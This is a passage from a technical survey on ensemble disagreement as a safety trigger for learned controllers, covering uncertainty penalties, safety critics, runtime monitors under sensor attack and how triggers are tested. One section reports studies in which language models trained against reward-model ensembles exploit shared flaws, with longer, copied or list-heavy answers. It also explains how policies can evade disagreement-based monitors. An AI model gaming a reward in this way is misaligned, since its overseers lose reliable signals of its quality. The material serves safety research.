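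Drift should be easier to detect in Frauenknecht and colleagues' system, because it predicts physical states that engineers can compare directly with the simulator's. They checked empirically that their tubes contain the reachable states, which would reveal a large bias shared by the ensemble's models in the situations they tried. The check provides little evidence about models that work from camera images.

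For those, engineers could apply Berger and colleagues' procedure to the filter itself. They could take the rollouts that the filter learned its safety values from, repeat the actions in a simulator, and look for cases where the simulated robot failed but the predicted one stayed safe with low disagreement. A Jenga tower is hard to simulate accurately, so for that task they could use recorded runs instead, give the model only the first image and the recorded actions, and check whether it predicts the collapse.

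## What happens when a policy is trained against the ensemble, or its sensors are attacked?

The detection rates reported earlier come from controllers trained without the disagreement score. But engineers also use the score during training, rewarding a policy for high predicted return and low disagreement. This draws the policy towards states where the ensemble members share an optimistic error, because in those states the predicted return is too high and disagreement is low.

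### How optimisation selects shared errors

Suppose a delivery robot must choose between three routes. Five ensemble members each predict the value of every route, which is the reward for arriving minus a penalty for any damage. The planner scores each route as the mean of these predictions minus twice their standard deviation, and picks the route with the highest score.

| Route | True value | Mean predicted value | Spread | Penalised score |
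|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Gravel track | 2 | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Shaded bend | −20 | 12 | 0.5 | 11 |

Without the penalty, the planner would choose the gravel track. The members were trained on little gravel data, so their spread is large, and the penalty correctly rules this route out. The planner then chooses the shaded bend, the worst of the three routes, because every member fails to detect a film on the road. A heavier penalty would not help, since the bend has both a higher prediction and a smaller spread than the main road.

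Such errors can be rare and still determine what the policy does. Suppose the ensemble members share such an error on 1 candidate action in 10,000. A controller that ignored the ensemble's predictions would choose such an action about once in 10,000 steps. A planner that compared 1,000 candidates at each step would encounter at least one in about 10% of steps, and would choose it whenever its inflated score was the highest. A test on randomly chosen actions would greatly understate this risk.

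The penalty can still be worthwhile if most large errors resemble the gravel track. For example, Seo and colleagues trained their fallback policy against a margin that included disagreement, and the ensemble still reduced failures.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, gave the penalised score a form that is still in use. They worked on offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from recorded data and cannot try out actions in the real environment. It practises inside a learned model instead, with the reward

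$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $u(s,a)$ is an estimate of the model's error there, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

Yu and colleagues proved that, with a suitable $\lambda$, a policy's true return is at least as high as its penalised return in the model. The proof assumes that $u$ is never smaller than the model's true error for any state or action. This assumption fails at the shaded bend, where the predicted value is 32 too high and the penalty removes only 1.

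MOPO estimates $u$ heuristically as the largest noise level that any member predicts, which measures aleatoric uncertainty rather than disagreement. MOReL, a method from the same year, uses the largest difference between any two members' predictions. Since then, $u$ has usually been interpreted as disagreement, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MOPO-style penalties in those terms. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses MOPO's original estimate, the largest predicted standard deviation.

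Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked how well such penalties track the model's true error. Their first test used recordings of the same simulated robot under other policies. For the second, they trained policies inside the model without any penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed those policies' actions in the simulator to measure the error at each step. The table gives rank correlations between penalty and error:

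| Penalty | Cheetah: other recordings | Cheetah: exploiting policies | Hopper: other recordings | Hopper: exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two members (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise level (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
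| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The first three penalties lost about a quarter of their correlation on the cheetah when the policies exploited the model, but almost none on the hopper. The last two were of little use on the cheetah in either test. An engineer could not have predicted these differences from the formulas, which all look like reasonable measures of uncertainty.

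The second test is also milder than it appears, because its policies were trained without a penalty on disagreement. They exploited the model's errors whether or not the ensemble members disagreed about them. A policy trained with the penalty would tend to avoid the errors the members disagree about and keep exploiting the rest, so the correlation on its rollouts could be even lower.

Lu and colleagues also treated the score as an alarm for sudden large errors. For the largest 1% of errors, the ensemble's standard deviation had a high AUROC of 0.93. But because such errors are rare, only about 25% of its alarms were correct, averaged over the possible detection rates.

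When Lu and colleagues tuned each task separately, the chosen penalty weight $\lambda$ ranged from 0.21 to 39, whereas the original MOPO experiments tried only 1 and 5. The tuned versions scored an average of 65.2 across 12 datasets, compared with 34.2 for MOPO. Lu and colleagues call tuning the weight for each environment unrealistic. A version with one setting for every task scored lower but still beat MOPO by 43%.

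Later methods have tried to make the penalty less sensitive to such choices, or to drop it. *UNIQ* (2026) notes that the scale of disagreement depends on the task, and rescales it using conformal calibration. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) warns that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make policies worse, and builds uncertainty about the dynamics into the training objective instead of penalising single steps.

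Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, removed the penalty. Their agent trains on rollouts from different ensemble members and maximises its average return. They use disagreement only to end rollouts in which it becomes too high. Across 33 datasets, the method performed about as well as the leading conservative methods, and it set new records on 7.

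The paper illustrates the choice with a small example of an agent that can play two slot machines. Its recorded data cover only one, which pays out half the time. Disagreement among the members is about ten times higher on the other machine, as the theory predicts. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays the familiar machine, even when the other would pay more. Without a penalty, it tries the unfamiliar machine first and then settles on the better one, so it loses a little money when the familiar machine is better. That approach is reasonable when a bad try loses only a small amount of money, but not when it could injure someone.

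Neither rescaling nor early stopping would expose the shaded bend. Rescaling keeps the three spreads in the same order, and early stopping would not trigger because a rollout along the bend would never reach a disagreement threshold.

### Reward models that agree on a flaw

Language models provide some of the clearest evidence of this selection effect. Developers train a reward model on human preferences, then use its scores to train a language model or choose between the language model's answers. Its answers can then score highly even when people would not prefer them, which researchers call reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models should help if its members make different mistakes.

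In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seeds, then made five reward models from each, using a different seed each time. They could then compare ensembles of five reward models that shared the first stage of training, called pretraining, with ensembles of five that did not.

In one test, a language model wrote several summaries of each Reddit post, and either a single reward model or an ensemble chose the best. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summaries with summaries from the same language model without this selection. It preferred the chosen summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

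These gains came mostly from averaging. Subtracting the members' standard deviation from the mean, as in the route example, made little difference. It did slightly better for smaller models on the summarisation task, but the plain mean was usually the best method or close to it.

As training against a reward model continued, pairs of reward models disagreed more about how to rank the new outputs, especially when they did not share pretraining. When one reward model was used to select outputs, others with the same pretraining also overrated them, while those with different pretraining scored them significantly lower. Comparing scores with a second reward model can therefore reveal that a policy has exploited the first, but only if the two do not have the same faults.

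Some faults survived even separate pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues found five changes in the outputs that ensembles did not prevent:

- A chat assistant wrote lists in about 50% of its answers, compared with about 8% in the human preference data.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long.
- They also copied passages from the original that were twice as long.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
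- They also left out numbers, which removes one way of being wrong.

The list habit appeared with three of the five members individually and with the full ensemble. The other habits appeared across the members in general. The preference data only slightly favored length and copying, but training amplified both far beyond anything in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moved its outputs into regions where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

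The improvement in win rates may also be overstated, because the larger reward model learned from the same preference data as the ensembles. A separate language model used as a judge still preferred the ensembles but detected more reward hacking.

Later research has looked for ensembles that need fewer computing resources or have more varied members. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes two designs, one in which members share most of a network and another in which each member has its own small set of extra weights. The second design reduced reward hacking more in a direct comparison. Both designs start from a common pretrained model, so they would not remove errors that come from pretraining.

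A follow-up, *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), found more disagreement where there was more hacking. The researchers prepared three versions of a language model, varying the strength of a setting meant to keep it close to its starting point. They then trained each version on school mathematics problems against three reward models. They measured damage by adding up how far the reward models' score, relative to its starting value, exceeded true accuracy.

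| Strength of the setting | Accumulated damage | Mean disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| Medium | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| High | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Disagreement rose in the same order as the damage. But between the last two rows, the damage more than tripled while disagreement rose by 3%, so a trigger would need a very precise threshold to separate those two conditions. The evidence is also weak, because three conditions would line up in this order by chance one time in six. In addition, the paper describes the gap between score and accuracy as mostly negative, which is hard to reconcile with a damage measure that counts only positive gaps.

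### A reward that stayed positive off the track

Disagreement can also be the whole reward. In disagreement-regularised imitation learning, five policies first learn to copy an expert. A separate learner then practises in the environment and receives +1 when the ensemble's disagreement score is at or below the 98th percentile of scores on the expert's data, and −1 when it is above. The learner also keeps training on the expert's actions.

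Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, tested this on a simulated racing car with camera-like images. They compared Gaussian learners, which draw steering and throttle commands from a bell curve, with Beta learners, which draw them from a distribution that cannot exceed the car's limits. The software clips any Gaussian command beyond those limits. The five ensemble members were Gaussian policies in every test.

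With Beta learners, the score often stayed below the threshold even when the car was driving badly or had left the track. The reward was therefore close to +1 for most steps and gave the learner almost no information about which actions were better.

The formula for the score may be partly responsible:

$$u(s,a) = a^{\top}\,\Sigma(s)\,a$$

Here $a$ contains the learner's two commands and $\Sigma(s)$ is the covariance of the members' commands, which measures how much they vary and whether they vary together. Doubling both of the learner's commands quadruples the score, although the members disagree as much as before. If both commands are zero, the score is zero however much the members disagree. The learner could therefore earn a positive reward by giving small commands, on or off the track. Petrazzini and Antonelo did not test whether this happened.

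The method still produced large gains when there was little data to copy. The table shows average game scores, where 900 counts as solving the task. Each row lists the best score from copying alone, the best score with the disagreement reward, and the score of the learner trained with that reward at the end of training.

| Expert data | Copying alone | Disagreement reward, best point | Same learner, end of training |
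|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run, clipped commands | 216 | 348 | 143 |
| 20 runs, clipped commands | 758 | 802 | 218 |
| 1 run, bounded commands | 161 | 341 | 184 |
| 20 runs, bounded commands | 794 | 738 | 267 |

With a single demonstration, the best scores were 61% and 112% higher than with copying alone. In a preliminary check on the game Breakout, the average score rose from 5 to 355 after one demonstration. Disagreement was a very useful guide in these cases, where the expert's data left large gaps.

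The last column shows that the policy got much worse in every row as training continued, and in three of the four it finished below the policy that had only copied the expert. Petrazzini and Antonelo found the best point by checking the real game score, which the disagreement reward is supposed to replace, so an engineer without such a score would not know when to stop training.

The almost constant reward cannot be the only cause of the decline, because Gaussian learners declined too. Larger ensembles, wider networks and changes to the reward did not prevent it. Each setting had only one main training run, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

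### Training away the signal

Some monitors use the policy's own entropy as their signal. Entropy is low when the policy nearly always chooses the same action. Many training methods include entropy in the objective, and Li argues in *RSCA* that this can suppress the signal a monitor needs. A policy rewarded during training for being decisive may stay decisive after conditions have changed and its choices have become wrong.

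Li illustrates this with a cart that balances a pole while gravity rises from 9.8 to 15 m/s². Lightweight policies failed at high gravity, and one trained agent's entropy had fallen to about 0.01 while its performance collapsed. The opposite failure also occurred when a switch based on entropy stayed with the slow backup planner in 99.5% of episodes, because a partly trained policy has high entropy everywhere.

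The argument applies only to some objectives. Li's formula subtracts entropy from the reward, whereas standard methods usually add it to encourage exploration. Li presents the formula as an illustration, not as a general criticism of entropy regularisation.

Ensemble disagreement did better in the same study. Five separately trained models predicted the next state, and the variance across their predictions rose by 57% on the cart task under the changed conditions. The policy's objective did not reward low variance. If it had, the ensemble could have lost this advantage.

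### Sensors under deliberate attack

Training selects errors that already exist in the ensemble. An attacker who controls a sensor can introduce new ones.

If a sensor's faults are random, engineers can measure its error rate and use it to estimate how often a monitor will miss a danger. If someone corrupts the readings on purpose, past errors no longer indicate how often, or when, the next ones will occur. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies how this affects runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches from an untrusted controller to a verified fallback. Checking that a reading came from the right device is not enough, because a genuine device can still deliver a misleading reading.

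The result gives a condition under which the switching decision still works when an attacker controls up to $q$ measurement channels. The monitor must be able to work out the safety-relevant quantity from the channels that remain after any $2q$ are removed.

Three independent distance sensors meet this condition for one corrupted sensor, because any two can be removed and the third still measures the distance. If one reading is false, the other two agree, so the monitor can reject it. With only two sensors, the monitor could detect a disagreement but not identify the correct reading. Five sensors are enough to tolerate two corrupted ones.

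The monitor only has to reconstruct the quantity that determines whether the system is safe, not the system's full state. In Al-Eryani's model of a mobile phone network with six cells, a monitor could reconstruct the full state with at most one corrupted channel. It could check a safety rule about a single cell with up to two corrupted channels, and a rule about the total load with up to three. For a rule about three alternating cells, the limit was still one.

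Five networks in an ensemble that read the same camera count as one channel, not five, because a false image reaches them all. Members with different sensors could provide redundancy, but only if enough of them could detect the danger without the corrupted sensors.

Al-Eryani proves the condition for a linear model without measurement noise, and for a monitor that intervenes only once the system has left its normal operating region. The proof does not directly cover neural networks that take camera images as input. With noise, the condition is still necessary, but meeting it no longer makes safety certain.

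A more cautious monitor can protect the system even when the condition fails. It starts the fallback whenever any state that fits the readings would be dangerous, so it can stop the system when the true state is safe. An attacker may be able to cause these stops deliberately.

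## What should be monitored besides disagreement?

The members of an ensemble can agree in the face of danger for several reasons, and each reason calls for a different additional signal.

| Why disagreement is low | Signal that could reveal the danger | What that signal misses |
|---|---|---|
| The members all predict the danger | Risk estimate, such as a safety critic | Dangers unlike those in its training data |
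| The input contains no trace of the cause | Another kind of sensor | Causes that neither sensor measures |
| The input contains no trace of the cause | Prediction residual | Causes that have not yet changed any measurement |
| The members share an error | Independent model or physical check, such as a light brake test | Errors that the second model also makes, or conditions that change after the test |

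### Estimating future harm

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the harm that will follow if a controller takes a given action and then carries on as usual. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues describe the standard version in *Safe But Not Sorry* (2025). It predicts the total future cost, and training moves each estimate towards

$$c + \gamma\,Q(s', a')$$

where $c$ is the cost of the current step and $Q(s',a')$ is the critic's own estimate for the next state and the action the controller would choose there. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, gives distant costs less weight.

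If a failure has a penalty of 1 and ends the run, and everything else has a penalty of 0, the critic's undiscounted estimate is the probability of failure. Suppose half the runs from a bend lead onto gravel, where 20% fail, and the other half lead onto asphalt, where none fail. The critic first learns a value of 0.2 for the gravel, then uses it to learn a value of 0.1 for the bend. If engineers set each penalty to the severity of the failure, the estimate becomes the expected harm, so it is higher for a possible collision with a pedestrian than for an equally likely one with a traffic cone.

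A reachability value records how close a run came to failure at its worst step, rather than summing penalties over all steps. Suppose each step within 1 m of a wall adds a penalty of 1. One car drives 0.8 m from the wall for ten steps. Another stays 5 m away except for a single step, in which it hits the wall. The summed penalties are 10 and 1, so the harmless run looks worse. The smallest distances are 0.8 m and 0 m, which correctly rank the collision as worse.

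A very high cost for collisions would also correct the order, but Bethell and colleagues note that critics often learn poorly from costs that are rare or vary widely. The reachability value also has a limitation, because it treats a distance of zero from a cone the same as a distance of zero from a person.

Reachability values are also hard to calculate exactly. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2026) reports that direct computation on a full grid is generally limited to systems with five dimensions. Neural networks can approximate the value for larger systems, but the approximations can be wrong. For example, the closest-approach value that Jeong and colleagues tested caught a much larger share of failures in navigation than in manipulation.

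### ThriftyDAgger: novelty or risk

ThriftyDAgger was an early attempt to combine disagreement with a critic. The critic estimates the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal, and the risk score is one minus this estimate. Because of the discount, the score is not simply the probability of failure. With a discount factor of 0.99, a run that is certain to succeed in 50 steps has a risk score of 0.39.

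Hoque and colleagues set the thresholds from data so that they didn't have to interpret this number. In their main test, the robot asked for help when its novelty or risk was in the top 1% of values from states it had already visited. The human kept control until the robot's proposed action was close to the human's own and the risk fell below the median.

The test task was to pick up a ring with a simulated robot arm and thread it over a cylinder. Hoque and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the two conditions:

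| Condition for requesting help | Success without help, after training | Success with help available | Requests per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty or risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 1.35 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 1.39 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 0.33 |

The novelty and risk conditions both clearly helped during training, but the evidence that risk added anything to novelty when help was available is weak. Both failures in the 40 runs came from the novelty-only group, which would happen about 24% of the time if novelty alone were as good as the two conditions together. Removing novelty hurt performance more than removing risk did, but the risk-only version also asked for help much less often, so a lower risk threshold might have prevented some of its failures.

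The conditions also changed what the robot learned. During training, the human took an average of 44 actions per successful run with the full method but only 8 with novelty alone. These extra demonstrations can't explain the whole improvement, because the human took an average of 35 with the risk-only version, which still succeeded in only 49 of 100 runs.

In a separate study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks, compared with 5.1 for the next best method, and made fewer requests for help. None of the other methods used ensemble disagreement alone, so the study doesn't show what the critic added.

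Later methods have replaced one or both scores. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) shows a mismatch between uncertainty estimates and the moments when humans intervene in simulated driving. Its robot learns to imitate those interventions instead. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a reward model that scores task progress to decide when to hand control to an expert.

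Neither replacement would probably help on the film-covered road from the earlier example. A human who cannot see the film has no reason to intervene, and the car makes normal progress until it brakes.

### Testing for disagreement, then for risk

Kim and colleagues use the two signals to adjust a safety filter based on a control barrier function, a formula that limits how quickly a robot may approach the edge of the safe region. Cautious settings slow the robot down early, while aggressive settings let it move faster but may leave it near an obstacle with no permitted action that its motors can carry out.

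Three networks predict the risk and the progress for each candidate setting. The risk score is the highest value of a safety loss over the predicted path, so it resembles a reachability value. The software then applies two tests:

1. It rejects the setting if the networks' disagreement exceeds a threshold based on familiar simulated runs.
2. It calculates the average risk in the worst 5% of outcomes that each network predicts, and rejects the setting if the highest of these averages exceeds a safety limit.

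Each network predicts a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so the average of the worst 5% is approximately

$$\mu + 2.06\,\sigma$$

Suppose the limit is 1 and all three networks predict a mean of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Their disagreement is zero, so the setting passes the first test. The second test measures risk and gives 1.22, which is over the limit, so it rejects the setting even though the networks agree.

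The software chooses the setting with the best predicted progress from those that pass both tests. In 100 trials with a simulated wheeled robot, a fixed cautious setting caused no failures but took 31.1 seconds on average to reach the goal. A fixed aggressive setting took 10.3 seconds when it succeeded, but failed in 39% of trials. The adaptive method had no failures and took 10.8 seconds. Kim and colleagues did not try either test alone, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. All their experiments were in simulation.

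### When the critic is uncertain

A critic can also be wrong about where the danger is. Bethell and colleagues plotted the cost that critics predicted across a simulated course with hazards. A standard critic underestimated the extent of the hazards. A conservative critic, whose training pushes its estimates higher, raised the predicted cost almost everywhere and blurred the boundary between safe and dangerous areas.

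An alternative, the Uncertain Safety Critic, adds caution mainly where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. It measures uncertainty by estimating how sensitive the critic's parameters are to each training example, so it doesn't need an ensemble. When the predicted cost of an action exceeds a tolerance, the software tries similar actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

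In one task, a wheeled robot had to press the correct button while avoiding eight hazards and three wrong buttons. The table gives the average cost per run during training and in ten later test runs:

| Agent | Cost in training | Cost in test runs | Test runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 9.5 | 71.4 | 90% |
| Standard critic | 6.0 | 0 | 50% |
| Conservative critic | 5.6 | 7.9 | 70% |
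| Uncertain Safety Critic | 6.0 | 15.9 | 100% |

The paper reports a cost reduction of nearly 40% on this task relative to the agent with no safety mechanism. The other two critics had similar or slightly lower costs in training, and all three exceeded the allowed cost of 5. The new critic's main advantage was that its robot finished the task every time. The differences between the critics in the last two columns are uncertain because there were only ten test runs and the costs varied widely.

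### A critic can share the ensemble's error

Adding a critic does not help if it makes the same mistake as the ensemble. Suppose engineers train a critic on the same dry-road stops as the five friction models. Every stop in that data from 15 m/s with an obstacle 20 m ahead ended safely, so the critic predicts almost no risk in the same situation on the film-covered road. The five models also agree, so neither signal raises an alarm before the car crashes.

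Hoque and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, saying that the risk estimate should be trusted only near the states used to train it. Their rule therefore relies on the novelty score to catch everything else, but that score is also low on the filmed road. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that ThriftyDAgger's effectiveness depends on the accuracy of both estimates.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest how this might happen in practice. The networks in one version of their system received data on only the closest obstacles, while those in the main version used every obstacle within sensor range. Both versions used the same two tests. The version with less information failed in 11%, 11% and 2% of trials on three simulated robots, while the main version never failed. The networks also differed in design, so missing information may not be the only cause, but the two tests did not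 prevent these failures.

Trying to make the critic more certain can hide a danger. The Uncertain Safety Critic finds training examples with high uncertainty and gives each one an artificial cost, which is the average of its nearest neighbours' costs. This works if nearby states are similarly safe. But if a rare slippery stretch lies among safe dry ones, the artificial cost is too low, and the critic becomes more confident in a wrong estimate. Bethell and colleagues limit the size of each such update in case the artificial costs are wrong, but the limit doesn't give the critic any information about the slippery stretch.

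Like the speed rule, the critic needs information that is free of the ensemble members' shared error. Crash records from filmed roads might provide it, but training a larger critic on the same stops on dry roads would not.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

A prediction residual is the difference between what a model predicted and what the sensors measured afterwards. On the filmed road, full braking slows the car at 3.9 m/s² instead of the predicted 7.8, a residual of 3.9. The members' predictions differ by only about 0.1, so the residual is about 40 times the spread.

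The residual between predicted and observed outcomes can expose both hidden causes and errors the ensemble members share, because it compares their predictions with the world instead of with each other. But it does not detect a danger that the model predicts correctly, since the residual is zero if the members predict a crash and the car crashes.

The residual, which is the difference between the prediction and the later measurement, also fails to reveal a cause that is missing from both. In Haklidir's simulated highway, hidden vehicles are recorded as zeros, so a network that correctly predicted those zeros would have a small residual however close the vehicles were.

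The other weakness is delay. In *TRIAGE* (2026), Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues doubled the mass of a cube that a simulated robot arm had to lift. The residual exceeded its threshold in only 12.4% of time steps, mainly while the arm was grasping or holding the cube, because the extra mass did not affect the arm's movements before contact. Such a late alarm may still help during a lift, but it may not leave enough time during an emergency stop.

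### Should either signal be enough?

An engineer with two signals must decide whether one alarm is enough to start the fallback or whether both must fire. Suppose signal A misses 30% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of safe runs, while signal B misses 40% and raises false alarms in 10%. If their errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

$$\text{misses with "either fires"} = 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$$

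$$\text{false alarms with "both fire"} = 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$$

The table also shows the case where the signals' misses overlap as much as possible, so that B misses every failure that A misses. False alarms are independent in both cases.

| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, shared | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| B alone | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Either fires | 12% | 30% | 14.5% |
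| Both fire | 58% | 40% | 0.5% |

When both signals miss the same failures, "either fires" catches no more failures than A alone but raises almost three times as many false alarms. A critic trained on the same data as the ensemble could share its misses in this way. Testing each signal separately would not reveal the overlap, because each signal's miss rate is the same in both columns.

ThriftyDAgger hands over control when either signal fires, and Kim and colleagues' software likewise rejects a setting that fails either test. In ThriftyDAgger, novelty triggered a handover in 1.15% of time steps and risk in another 0.79%, so the combined rate was nearly twice the 1% target for each signal. Part of the benefit of a second signal may come from these extra alarms, so a fair comparison would lower the single signal's threshold until both systems had the same false-alarm rate.

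Requiring both signals makes more sense when a false alarm is itself dangerous, as when it causes sudden braking on a busy motorway. It is a poor choice when the signals detect different kinds of failure. If a critic detects a familiar bottleneck, for example, the safety response would not trigger, because the ensemble does not disagree there.

Requiring one signal to fire several times in a row creates a similar trade-off. In *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020), Ablett, Marić and Kelly train a network to distinguish expert from non-expert behaviour, and stop the robot only after the network gives several low scores in a row. The software requires more low scores after a human supervisor rejects an alarm, and fewer after the supervisor has to stop the robot without one. This adapts the trigger to the supervisor's judgement, but requiring more low scores delays the alarm. Ablett and colleagues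 restrict the method to tasks with relatively slow movements.

### Separate responses to separate causes

The two alarms need not start the same fallback. Kumar and colleagues gave their robot arm one response to noisy sensors and another to changed physics:

- If a reading is unusually far from those in normal operation, the software replaces it with the average of five new readings.
- If the prediction residual is too high, the software reduces the robot's action by 30%.

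They call the second signal epistemic uncertainty, but it measures the difference between the average prediction of five networks and the outcome, not the disagreement among the networks. To keep sensor noise from increasing this difference, they trained the networks to predict the correct change from both clean and noisy readings.

For comparison, another controller applied both responses whenever either signal fired. The table shows how often the arm lifted the cube in 1,000 simulated runs per condition:

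| Controller | Normal | Noisy sensors | Double mass | Noise and double mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 100% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 44.6% |
| Either signal starts both responses | 96.8% | 80.6% | 70.1% | 59.4% |
| Each signal starts its own response | 99.6% | 94.2% | 84.2% | 80.4% |

Separating the responses raised success from 59.4% to 80.4% in the hardest condition. With a heavier cube and accurate sensors, the combined controller did worse than no monitoring. It kept replacing good readings with slightly worse ones, which outweighed the benefit of gentler movements. The problem was that its response didn't match the cause, not that it acted on either signal, since the separate controller did that too.

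The results for noisy sensors are probably optimistic, because the software generated the new readings from the simulator's true state, whereas a real robot would have to filter its noisy measurements. The result for the heavier cube depends less on this shortcut, since reducing an action requires no hidden information.

Prediction errors were five to ten times larger when the robot was running than in the recorded data, and more than 98% of normal time steps exceeded the original residual threshold. Kumar and colleagues corrected this with a 300-step calibration run under normal conditions.

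## How should a trigger be tested before deployment?

Kumar and colleagues could correct their threshold because the alarm fired almost all the time, which made the fault obvious. Missed dangers are harder to notice, because a trigger that misses a film on the road looks the same as one that is correctly silent on a dry road. To find them, engineers have to create dangerous situations on purpose and measure the harm without relying on the trigger.

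### Define harm without the ensemble

Engineers should decide which outcomes count as harm, and how severe each one is, before they look at any disagreement scores. In the emergency-stop example, hitting a cone had a severity of 2 and hitting a pedestrian had a severity of 5,000. A collision sensor, a human judge or the simulator's record can then show what happened in each test run.

If engineers labelled a run as dangerous only when the ensemble members disagreed, every error the members shared would count as safe. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that groups of automated judges have the same problem unless there is an outside reference or a further assumption about their errors.

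*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the probability that a system will break a safety rule within a set number of steps, given its true state. For a plane approaching a runway with ground traffic, the risk depends on where the vehicles actually are. Even an ideal monitor can misjudge it, because it receives only sensor readings. Skurka and colleagues note that the definition can also include the size of the impact.

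Many tests use a more convenient target and check whether a score rises on unfamiliar inputs, such as letters shown to a network trained on digits. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how well detecting unfamiliar inputs catches actual errors. They simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images and combined it with two types of image classifier on 27 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests, because classifiers also make mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

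The share of errors that come from familiar inputs depends on the mix of inputs, and could be much higher in deployment. Suppose a classifier is right on 93% of familiar images and always wrong on new kinds of object, which make up 1% of its inputs. Familiar images then cause 87% of its errors, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss all of those errors.

A detector that flags unfamiliar images also rejects correct answers. When Guérin and colleagues tripled the brightness of test images, one network still classified 55% of them correctly. They also found that the monitor best at detecting unfamiliar images was not always the best at detecting errors, so engineers who test against the wrong target can choose the wrong monitor.

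Errors are easy to label in a test, where the correct answers are known, but not after deployment. As a substitute for labels in flight, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction when the internal features that the network's output normally relies on are missing. Engineers would still need correct answers to find out how many errors this rule catches.

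### List the hazards, including invisible ones

It is safer to list hazards by working backwards from the harm than by starting from what the camera shows, because the camera does not show the film on the road. A car might hit a pedestrian because it braked late or because the brakes had little effect. Worn tyres, a heavy load or an invisible film could all weaken braking without appearing in the image.

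The list should also include familiar situations with little room for error, such as a fork close to a person's mouth, and changes since training, such as a moved loading bay. If someone might tamper with a sensor, the list should include false readings too.

A system's operating rules can exclude a hazard that no monitor checks for. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) examines a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The operating rules required clear daylight with no fog or rain. But the dataset contained no weather records, so the monitor for these rules checked only the aircraft's position and attitude. When the researchers added artificial fog to the images, those values stayed the same, so this monitor could not detect the fog.

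### Fix the threshold on separate data

Engineers need to fix the threshold before the main test, using data they won't use again. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 monitors for image classifiers against nine threats, including blur, new kinds of object and deliberate attacks. Thresholds worked best when the tuning data contained normal images and examples of the threat the monitor would face in the test. Performance fell without examples of that threat, and adding examples of the other eight did not make up for it.

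The rule for choosing the threshold matters too. A common rule maximises F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In 116 of 864 experiments, it produced a threshold that rejected every image in the test set. For unknown threats, Dang and colleagues recommend using only normal data and maximising

$$\sqrt{\text{share of errors rejected} \times \text{share of correct predictions accepted}}$$

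A monitor that rejects everything accepts no correct predictions, so it scores zero. The formula works only if the model makes some errors on normal data, as image classifiers usually do. Normal drives may contain no crashes, so engineers often choose a threshold that gives a target false-alarm rate, for instance by conformal calibration.

They then have to check that rate in new runs. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robot policies, includes a monitor modelled on SAFE, the detector trained on a policy's internal features. The monitor's threshold was meant to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, but the actual rate was 26.5%. The monitor still ranked failures well, so a test of ranking alone would not have revealed the problem.

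### Run the deployed policy in closed loop

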